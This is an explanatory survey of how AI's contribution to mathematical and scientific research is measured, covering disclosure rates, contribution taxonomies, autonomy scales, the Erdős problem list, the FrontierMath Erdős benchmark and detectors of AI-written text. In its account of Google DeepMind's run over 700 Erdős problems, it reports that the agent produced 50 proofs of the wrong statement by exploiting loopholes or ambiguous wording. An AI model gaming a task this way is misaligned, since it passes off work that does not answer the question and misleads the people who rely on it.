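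De Bie also emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement or suggest improvements. Of about 300 authors, 33 had replied when De Bie wrote up the experiment. Several promised to add a statement, some refused to name the model they had used, and some replies were AI-generated.

Disclosure of AI use in mathematics has grown quickly. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share had been 4% in April, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. These figures do not form one continuous series, because De Bie looked at only two areas and "used for the mathematics" is a lower bar than "a substantial research contribution".

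A rising disclosure rate may also mean that more mathematicians are using AI, that more of those who use it are saying so, or both. De Bie's emails were meant to increase disclosure among those who use it. Springer has told one journal's editorial board that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026, so disclosure will probably jump again whether or not use does. But if authors who used no AI must also submit a statement, the requirement will remove the ambiguity of papers without one.

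Disclosure rates are lower in other fields. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes Peking University research on a much larger set of more than 75,000 journal papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them (0.1%) disclosed AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using them.

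About 70% of the journals had clear rules on disclosure, so a lack of rules cannot be the main reason. According to The Scientist, suspected AI text was about as common in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates from word frequencies that 89% of biomedical papers had an excess of AI-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. Most of this evidence concerns help with writing, though. An author who used a model to polish the English may not have used AI for the research, and De Bie notes that authors often don't have to disclose language editing.

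### What a statement should contain

De Bie recommends stating which model was used, which theorem or section it helped with, and whether it was used to explore ideas, prove something or review the argument. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, agrees that disclosures should describe what the AI was used for, but would normally leave out the product's name to avoid advertising it. The name is useful for measurement because without it, nobody can tell whether a rise in AI's contributions came from a new model or from mathematicians using an old one more.

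Guo also proposes judging the human contribution by subtracting every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. Credit would go to what remained, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a new concept. Unlike a disclosure statement, this test doesn't rely on authors' honesty, because an evaluator can run the tools. But it measures what AI could have done, which would change with every new model. The test could also fail after publication, because a model trained on the paper might reproduce an idea it would never have found on its own.

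Many journals already use a standard list of human contributions, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). Authors report who performed each of its 14 roles, which range from conceptualization and formal analysis to supervision and funding acquisition. A CRediT statement shows that somebody took part in a task but not how much they did.

Even so, these statements may contain indirect evidence of AI's effect. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* analyses them for 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, fewer team members took part in the same task. In newly formed teams, the share of co-authors with a writing role was 3 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, and the share who helped develop the ideas was 2.7 points lower. Teams whose members had all worked together before showed little change.

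One explanation is that researchers now get from AI some of the help they used to get from new colleagues. However, the data do not show which teams used AI, so anything else that changed how new teams divided their work after 2022 could have produced the same pattern.

Stefano Bianchini and Georgiana-Ioana Coroama, who carried out that analysis, propose adding AI to the taxonomy directly. Their version, CRediT-AIR, rates AI's involvement in each role from 0 to 5 and names the tools. They filled it in for their own paper, with ChatGPT and Claude as the tools:

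| Roles | People | AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, data curation, visualization | Coroama | Highest ratings: AI did much of the work |
| Formal analysis | Coroama | 3 |
| Investigation, drafting, reviewing and editing | Both | 3 |
| Conceptualization, methodology, validation | Both | 2 |
| Resources, supervision, project administration, funding | Bianchini | 0 |

This statement gives readers far more information than the two names on the byline. Thousands of such statements would show which tasks AI is taking over and how quickly. But the ratings can't be averaged into a single figure for AI's share of the work, because the roles differ in size and a 4 does not mean twice as much work as a 2. A similar proposal, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), focuses on which tasks researchers delegated to AI and how much human oversight those tasks required.

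Feng and colleagues record the order of events on a "human-AI interaction card". In the card for a paper on independent sets in graphs, a person asks for a proof of an inequality, and the model Gemini 3 Deep Think returns a correct one. The person then asks for a harder extension, and Aletheia replies with an outline that contains the crucial ideas. Finally, people work out the details and find simpler proofs. A CRediT-AIR rating of 3 for formal analysis would fit this history, but also one in which people had the ideas and AI filled in the details.

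The card links to the original prompts and outputs, so other mathematicians can check it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that many collaborations are too complicated for this format. For those, they suggest publishing at least the exchanges that contain AI's essential insights.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and proposes software that tracks where each part of a discovery came from and pays small royalties to the contributors. This would reduce the need for self-reporting, but somebody would still have to decide how much each part was worth, which would again mean choosing between the Shapley value and other sharing rules.

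### Autonomy scales

An autonomy scale replaces these details with a single level, like the scale used for self-driving cars. The table compares four scales. Its rows match only roughly because the scales divide the range of autonomy at different points.

| AI's part | Feng and colleagues | Caparelli Piochi | CRediT-AIR, for each role | *ZGCM-1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minor | H: people produce the core mathematics | 1, tool: carries out specified computations | 0, none; 1, occasional suggestions | L1 |
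| Supporting | H | 2, assistant: offers options, and people decide | 2: supports specific parts | L2 |
| Substantial | C: people and AI both contribute something essential | 3, collaborator: generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate | 3: contributes substantially, with extensive human involvement | L3: manages routine work, and people approve important decisions |
| Leading | A: produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention | 4, autonomous discoverer: does independent research from start to finish | 4, performs much of the activity; 5, largely autonomous | L4: plans and carries out work towards goals that people set |
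| Chooses the goals | No separate level | No separate level | No separate level | L5: also identifies research objectives |

The last column comes from *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about building an AI model for mathematics and search. Its team rated AI's autonomy in each of the project's research and development tasks. The ratings ranged from L2 to L4 and were higher for operational tasks than for design. The team therefore prefers rating each task separately over giving the whole project one level, and warns that the levels do not measure productivity or output quality.

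The eigenweights paper's autonomy rating depends on the scale. People posed the question, Aletheia answered it for three families of cases, and people wrote the paper. Feng and colleagues rate it A, their highest level of autonomy. On the *ZGCM-1* scale it would be L4, one level below the top, because people set the goal. Caparelli Piochi's definitions could support level 4, because the core findings came from AI, or level 3, because AI did not do the research from start to finish. CRediT-AIR would give no overall rating, but it might put AI at 5 for formal analysis and near 0 for conceptualization.

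The highest level can mean different things on different autonomy scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI, it is an agent that works for hours or days on a plan that a person has outlined. That fits L4 on the *ZGCM-1* scale. If newspapers report that an AI system has "reached the highest level of autonomy", readers need to know whether that level includes choosing the research question.

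Caparelli Piochi uses AlphaFold as the example of level 1, a tool that deserves a citation or a mention in the methods section. That level fits its autonomy, since people tell it which protein to work on. But a structure it predicts may be a paper's main finding, and a scale based on who produced the core content would rate that paper much higher. Caparelli Piochi assumes that an AI system's autonomy, its intellectual contribution and the opacity of its reasoning increase together, but AlphaFold combines low autonomy with a large contribution and reasoning that people cannot easily follow.

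Opacity matters because people find it hard to answer for an argument they do not understand. Caparelli Piochi would make authors accountable for the validation protocol, the procedure they use to test AI's result. They would answer for the rigor of the tests, for disclosing their limits, and for deciding to publish despite any remaining doubt. At levels 3 and 4, a paper would have to state what AI contributed, and named people would take responsibility for specific parts of the work.

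This would let Ana, the mathematician with the AI-generated proof, publish it after a computer had checked it, even if she could not follow every step. It would work less well for attribution, because a correct proof can still use somebody else's idea without credit. Her protocol would also have to include a search for earlier work.

### Autonomy, importance and dependence on AI

An autonomy rating doesn't measure whether a result matters, so Feng and colleagues rate mathematical significance separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 0 is a result suitable as a contest problem or student exercise, level 1 is a minor new result, level 2 is good enough for a research journal, level 3 belongs in one of the top five mathematics journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They rate the eigenweights paper A2, the paper on independent sets C2 and the one on arithmetic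 volumes H2, but some of their solutions to Erdős problems only A0.

Level 2 is deliberately wide. It covers most papers by professional mathematicians, from the very minor to the extremely influential, because finer levels would lead to arguments about the value of human work. Two A2 results can differ enormously in importance, so counting A2 papers would not measure progress. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. The million-dollar problem that OpenAI's agents solved in September probably belongs above level 2, though experts in the field would have to decide where.

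The levels do not measure AI's counterfactual contribution either. Suppose a conversation with an AI system leads a mathematician to a key idea or reference, but the system makes no mathematical contribution of its own. Feng and colleagues would rate the result H, even if the research would never have happened without AI. A result can also be rated A even if another team was about to prove it by hand. An estimate of how much AI speeds up mathematics based on the share of A-rated papers could therefore be too low or too high.

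### Can the ratings be trusted?

In all these examples, people rated their own work, and they may have reasons to understate or overstate AI's part. Times Higher Education reports that fear of stigma may explain the low rate of disclosure in journals. Caparelli Piochi blames a lack of recognised ways to credit AI, which encourages researchers to hide its contribution and claim full credit. One survey of 416 researchers listed on the poster found that 37% used AI for manuscripts but only 14% disclosed it.

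Feng and colleagues describe an incentive to exaggerate AI's role in mathematics, because a result attracts far more attention if AI seems to have produced it. AI companies also gain commercially from impressive results. Reports from biomedical journals probably understate AI's part, while announcements of solutions to famous problems may overstate it, so a single correction factor would not work.

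Outsiders often cannot check a company's account of what its AI did when the company announces a result. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024. More than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Honest raters could also disagree, because terms such as "essential", "substantial" and "core" require judgement. The ratings described here come from the teams involved, so they do not show how closely independent raters would agree. Experts sometimes disagree even on simpler questions, such as whether a solution is correct. When seven experts assessed one of Aletheia's solutions in a set of research-level test problems, five judged it correct and two did not. Having several mathematicians independently rate the same prompts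 and outputs would show how much a rating depends on the rater.

Published ratings also leave out failures. The eigenweights paper came from a wider effort to test AI on research problems, and the agents made no autonomous progress on most of them. People had to notice which attempts had succeeded and decide which were worth developing, but this work does not lower the paper's rating.

Another gap is how much human mathematics a system starts with. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a range from systems with access to the whole literature to a hypothetical "MathZero", which would get only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest. They also suggest training a language model only on mathematics from before a certain date, then comparing its discoveries with what people later found. The experiment would not rely on disclosure statements, and it would provide evidence about what AI can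 discover from a given body of human knowledge.

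## Registers of solved problems: the Erdős list

Disclosure statements and autonomy ratings cover only the results that authors chose to publish. A list of open problems partly avoids this difficulty, because somebody wrote it before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. A problem's age is also some evidence of how long it might have stayed open without AI. In mathematics, other people can check the solutions, increasingly by computer.

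Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof assistant such as Lean confirms only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the original question, whether the result is new and how the proof came about, and attribution depends mainly on the last two judgments.

### Bloom's list and Tao's wiki

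Mathematicians and AI companies have mostly used the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed problems throughout his career and offered cash prizes for some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website where anyone can comment on a problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes one exchange there about a problem on square-free numbers. The mathematician van Doorn posted some progress made without AI. Later that day Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that the argument had a flaw, but after a few more messages he agreed that the argument was correct.

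AI's first large effect on the list was to find old solutions. In October 2025 a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it supplied a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found" solutions, though it had located existing ones rather than solved the problems itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company faced a backlash and Weil deleted the post.

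Tao later started a public wiki that separates these kinds of help. The last column of the table, which is not part of the wiki, relates each category to AI's counterfactual contribution.

| Category | What happened | Probable counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | An AI system produced a solution, and nobody has found an earlier one | A new result, though someone else might have found it soon |
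| AI alongside literature found later | An AI system produced a solution, and people then found one already in print | Little or none |
| AI building on known literature | An AI system adapted or extended a published argument | The added step, which a reader of the earlier paper might also have taken |
| Human–AI collaboration | People and AI both worked on the solution | Depends on what the people could have done alone |
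| Literature search | An AI system located a published solution that the website had missed | No new theorem, but nobody needs to work on the problem again |

AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and early 2026. Scientific American found that most of this help was literature search. In many other cases language models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two a model produced an original proof with little human input. AI's contribution over these months could therefore be given as about 100 problems or as few as two, depending on which categories are counted.

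According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom's website listed 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. The other 565 include problems people solved long before the website existed, so this total doesn't measure AI's work either. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had by then solved three to five problems that were both difficult and important.

### Three problems

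Problem 728 belongs under "AI alone", but people still helped. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. Tao called the solution to problem 728 a milestone because AI had found it "more or less autonomously". "More or less" refers to some feedback from people after a first attempt. The website's users also had to reconstruct what Erdős had meant to ask. They found no earlier proof, though they found similar results with similar proofs.

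GPT-5.2 Pro also solved problem 397. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the problem later turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution therefore belongs under "AI alongside literature found later". This discovery didn't change the AI's work, but it reduced the work's contribution to knowledge to almost nothing. Any entry under "AI alone" could be reclassified in the same way, so a count of such entries is always provisional.

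The contest solution may also have been in the model's training data. Following a lecture by Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős* describe a range of what a model might be doing, from reproducing a solution from its training data to recombining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Experts often find it hard to say where a particular proof falls in this range.

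The unit distance conjecture, problem 90, is a much stronger case. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs are exactly one unit apart. Here o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow at most slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory. It showed that for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

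Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many consider it worthy of a top journal. The problem had attracted many papers and partial results, so neglect cannot explain why it stayed open for 80 years. OpenAI says the solution came from a general-purpose model it had been testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The solution fits under "AI alone", although people chose the collection and recognised the success.

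Days later Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude Mythos, had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If so, the counterfactual contribution depends heavily on the baseline, because a disproof might have come only a few days later without OpenAI's model but decades later without any AI.

### A run over 700 problems

None of these cases tells us how often AI fails. A run by Google DeepMind supplies a denominator. In December 2025 the company tried its mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Experts didn't have time to read hundreds of proofs, so an AI verifier screened them first. The numbers then fell at each stage:

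| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions left after the AI verifier's screening | 212 |
| Candidates that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question that Erdős intended | 13 |
| New solutions that the agent found autonomously | 4 |

Of the graded candidates, 137 failed because of plain errors. Another 50 were correct proofs of the wrong statement, usually because the agent had exploited a loophole or an ambiguity in the wording. Nine of the remaining 13 were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other four amount to about 0.6% of the problems the agent tried, and Feng and colleagues rated some of them as negligible in significance. The true number of correct proofs could be higher, because nobody read the ones that the verifier rejected.

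Requiring formal proofs removes the errors, but the results still need interpretation. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran another agent on 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had already translated into Lean, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that these nine belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously settled four of them. It proved only a variant of another problem, and two of the three parts of a sixth. The remaining problem now has the status "solved", but it used the term "density", which has several meanings, and one version of the question is still open. The same run therefore produced nine, seven, five or four successes, depending on how they are counted.

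### Tao's caveats

Tao has warned against reading the wiki as a scoreboard, partly because the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by orders of magnitude. Bloom has made the same criticism. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure until the website revived interest in them, and they yielded to small modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom's exceptions are the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, which OpenAI's Astra model solved in August 2026. All three were famous in their fields. Counting these together with dozens of forgotten questions hides the most important part of the year's progress.

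Tao also notes that mathematicians had hardly tried many of the problems, so a problem's age is weaker evidence of counterfactual contribution than it seems. A question from 1960 may have stayed open because everyone who tried it failed, or because hardly anyone tried. The number of earlier papers about a problem would be better evidence than its date. The website also does not reliably record when each problem was solved, which makes it harder to tell whether the number solved per year has risen.

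The last caveat is that people announce their successes but not their failures. When OpenAI published Astra's results on ten problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown did mention that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But no one can calculate a success rate without a list of those problems. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that companies also often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the amount of human guidance.

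OpenAI disclosed somewhat more in October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts, arranged in 372 groups of results, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. By OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 groups were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so full solutions amounted to about 6% of the problems attempted.

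Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The company published its prompts for only ten results, so for the rest, outsiders know roughly how often the model succeeded but not what people told it.

### The expertise behind a simple prompt

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR warns that expertise may have gone into choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the solutions even when the prompt seems to have needed no mathematical knowledge. It quotes several such prompts, including one about the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function describe how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line.

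In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

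Claude did not prove the hypothesis in this attempt. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. It did so by combining recent work by Aryan, and by Baluyot and three colleagues, with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. Claude made the mathematical choices in the search, but specialists had spent years developing the results it combined.

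Experts also helped at the end. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the proof and wrote a shorter account of it, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, who specialise in the area, examined the paper. Claude had used earlier results by Goldston and other mathematicians. A register that recorded only the prompt would list this as work by an AI system and a layman. But Sumner could not have judged whether the paper was right, and Claude recommended that a number theorist check it.

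The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was separate work, and people contributed to it differently. Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's description of months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

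In August, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. The November proof made the August bound obsolete, however much the two arguments share, because it showed that all of the zeros lie on the line. Claude's 67.2% was the best result for about three months. The result's lasting value depends on whether mathematicians can use the method elsewhere.

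The two cases also show that "human–AI collaboration" is too broad a category for measuring how much of the work each did. Alpöge checked a finished proof in August, but guided the search for months before the November proof. Logs could separate these roles, and Anthropic published transcripts of the August sessions. The phrase "far outpaced me" suggests that Claude's share of the November work grew over time, but doesn't show how much Alpöge's earlier guidance mattered.

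### AI involvement and difficulty

In early 2026, Tao observed that the more of an Erdős solution AI had produced, the easier or less original it tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people found very similar published proofs for many of them. Harder problems required more human work, which suggests that AI was handling routine mathematics.

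AI broke the pattern within months by disproving the famous unit distance conjecture with an original method. Problems 146 and 183 followed in August. By October, according to Quanta Magazine, most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of them to be of the highest theoretical interest. Tao's observation held for January's models but is no longer a good general rule.

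A similar pattern may still hold at the limit of what models can do. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem that AI helped to solve in 2026, and it took an expert months of work with Claude, while models solved easier problems from one prompt. One explanation is that models still need expert help with the hardest problems, although the level of difficulty at which they need it rose during the year. Another is that experts only spend months on problems that matter, so the most important results would involve the most human effort even if some of it were unnecessary. Giving a later model the same problem without guidance could distinguish between these explanations, provided the published proof was not in its training data.

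### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to address Tao's objections. In August 2026 Bloom reviewed the 652 problems still open and picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. He chose only problems whose solution, if a person had produced it, would be good enough for a high-level journal. His selection contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

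Every AI system gets one attempt at each of the same 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. It works without human help or internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and a separate program checks that it has proved exactly the right statement. The results therefore include failures as well as successes, and the cost is known. Because the problems were open, no model could have memorised a complete solution.

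Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one for $218 and the other for $247. At a success rate of 3%, the average cost per solution is about $10,000, including failed attempts.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this cost $405 and so did not count. The conjecture, problem 1 on Bloom's list, was posed by Erdős in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, with a largest member of 2^(n−1). Other people had found sets with a smaller largest member, but Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member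 is below that fraction of 2^n.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three. A single attempt can therefore miss problems that a model can solve, and the 3% score depends on the budget as well as the model's ability.

The table sets this result beside the other runs for which the number of problems attempted is known.

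| Run | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 700 open problems | 4, excluding those with solutions in print | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 statements | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 selected conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems from many areas | About 234, by OpenAI's count | 6% |

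The selection of problems, the budget and the standard of proof all changed from run to run, so the rising percentages are not a trend. Astra's 3% is arguably the most impressive of the first three results, because Bloom had removed the easy problems.

FrontierMath Erdős has its own distortions. Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still score zero. The problems also overlap. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all the sums of pairs are different, and one new insight might solve several. Three more conjectures are the possible answers to a single question, so proving one would settle all three.

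Bloom admits that the choice of problems is one mathematician's judgement. The benchmark also omits two things that matter for attribution: a human comparison group and the work of finding good questions. Without a comparison group, it measures what AI can do alone, not how much sooner a result arrives because of AI. On finding questions, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right lemma much harder than proving it.

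Fixing the list in advance also works only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. Future models may learn those proofs in training. Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest, but that would leave at most 51 problems after two months.

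## Papers, citations and patents

The Erdős list covers about 1,200 questions in mathematics. Databases of papers cover every field over many decades, so researchers can compare large numbers of papers that involved AI with those that did not. But the databases don't record which papers involved AI. Researchers must infer this from the text, and their mistakes affect every estimate of what AI changed.

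### Detecting AI as a research method

Some scientists use AI as a method, for example to classify images of cells, while others use it only to improve their English. A detector built for one of these uses usually misses the other.

The simplest way to find AI methods is to search titles and abstracts for terms such as "neural network". In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) compiled 60 terms that four colleagues all classified as AI-related. But a search for these terms also finds essays that criticise neural networks without using one. The team therefore gave each abstract to a language model, which copied out the sentences about methods, listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not.

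Human coders checked 911 of the abstracts. Of the papers that the model labelled as using AI, 83.0% did use it (precision). The model correctly labelled 96.2% of the papers that used AI (recall). The coders agreed with one another on only about 75% of the labels, so part of the error comes from the vagueness of the term "AI".

Precision is probably lower in the full database, because the team chose a sample with a far higher share of AI papers. Suppose 85 of 1,000 papers use AI and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the other 915. The resulting false positives, about 46 papers, would inflate the count by 54%. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), which classifies how papers use the AI models they cite, calculates similar inflation for its own data at the same error rate.

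Abstracts also leave out a lot of AI use. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared the abstracts of about 348,000 papers in the journal PLOS ONE with the full texts and found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts. The abstracts seem to omit almost three-quarters of the cases, although nobody measured how many of the full-text cases were false positives.

### Detecting AI-assisted writing

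Programs that label a single document as written by a human or a machine make many mistakes. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that they are unreliable on edited text and biased against non-native English writers. Most researchers instead estimate what share of a whole collection of papers shows signs of AI.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes one such method. Researchers measure how often each word occurs in human text and in text that a language model has modified, then calculate which mixture of the two best fits a new collection. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, report that the method's error was below 3.5% in earlier tests. The estimate depends on which model and prompt produced the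 comparison text. Kobak points out that two teams used this method on computer science abstracts from early 2024, and one estimated the modified share at 35% while the other estimated 18%.

Kobak's own method needs no machine-written text for comparison. It uses words that became unusually common after ChatGPT came out, including ordinary ones such as "these". In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these", but the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted only 33%. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, 33% of them would have contained it anyway, so 100 edited abstracts can add at most 67 to the count. The excess of 17 percentage points therefore requires AI editing in at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts. In general,

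AI share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Searching for any of a large set of marker words brings this minimum closer to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

The estimates depend heavily on the method. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used only the gap between observed and expected word frequencies and found AI processing in at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The newer method gives 31% for the same year, in a somewhat different set of papers. Comparing the older method's figure for 2024 with the newer method's figure for 2025 would therefore greatly overstate the growth.

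All these methods assume that human vocabulary would have kept to its earlier trend, but people may pick up words from chatbots or avoid words that have become embarrassing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million full texts and found that 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. "Delve", the best-known sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, so a detector that relied on it would have shown a fall in AI use.

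| Method | What it detects | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI terms | Papers that mention AI | Includes papers that only discuss AI |
| Language model reading abstracts (Castro-Torres and colleagues) | AI as a research method | Precision 83.0%, recall 96.2%; misses methods that the abstract omits |
| Detector for single documents | AI-written text | Unreliable on edited text; biased against non-native writers |
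| Mixture of word frequencies | Share of AI-modified text in a collection | Below 3.5% in tests, but estimates of 18% and 35% for similar abstracts |
| Marker words (Kobak) | Share of papers with some AI editing | Within 2 points in simulations, if human vocabulary keeps to its trend |

Kobak estimates that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI by the end of 2025. This figure includes papers in which a model edited only part of the text, so it does not measure AI's share of the work in biomedical research. In passages of equal length, the share with signs of AI was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, it was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the United Kingdom, as one would expect if many authors use AI mainly to write in English.

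### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the largest study of AI as a research method. It covers 41.3 million papers from January 1980 to March 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where most work on AI methods themselves appears.

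To find the AI papers, the researchers took BERT, an older language model, and trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences. It then classified each paper in the database by its title and abstract, and flagged 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as AI papers. Experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts for each paper. Against these labels, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.875 out of a maximum of 1.

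| Measure | AI compared with non-AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times more |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times more |
| Years until a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.33 instead of 8.70 |
| Team size | 1.33 fewer people, mostly junior scientists |
| Range of topics | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between follow-on papers | 22% less |

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and measured the distance from the centre of the group to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for non-AI papers. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

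The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't count topics that disappeared or measure how science changed after AI. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their other work, science as a whole would cover at least as wide a range of topics as before.

Hao and colleagues looked at papers that cite the same earlier paper and measured the share of possible pairs in which one cites the other. This share was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. They interpret this as crowding, in which many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. AI papers are concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which may explain much of the pattern.

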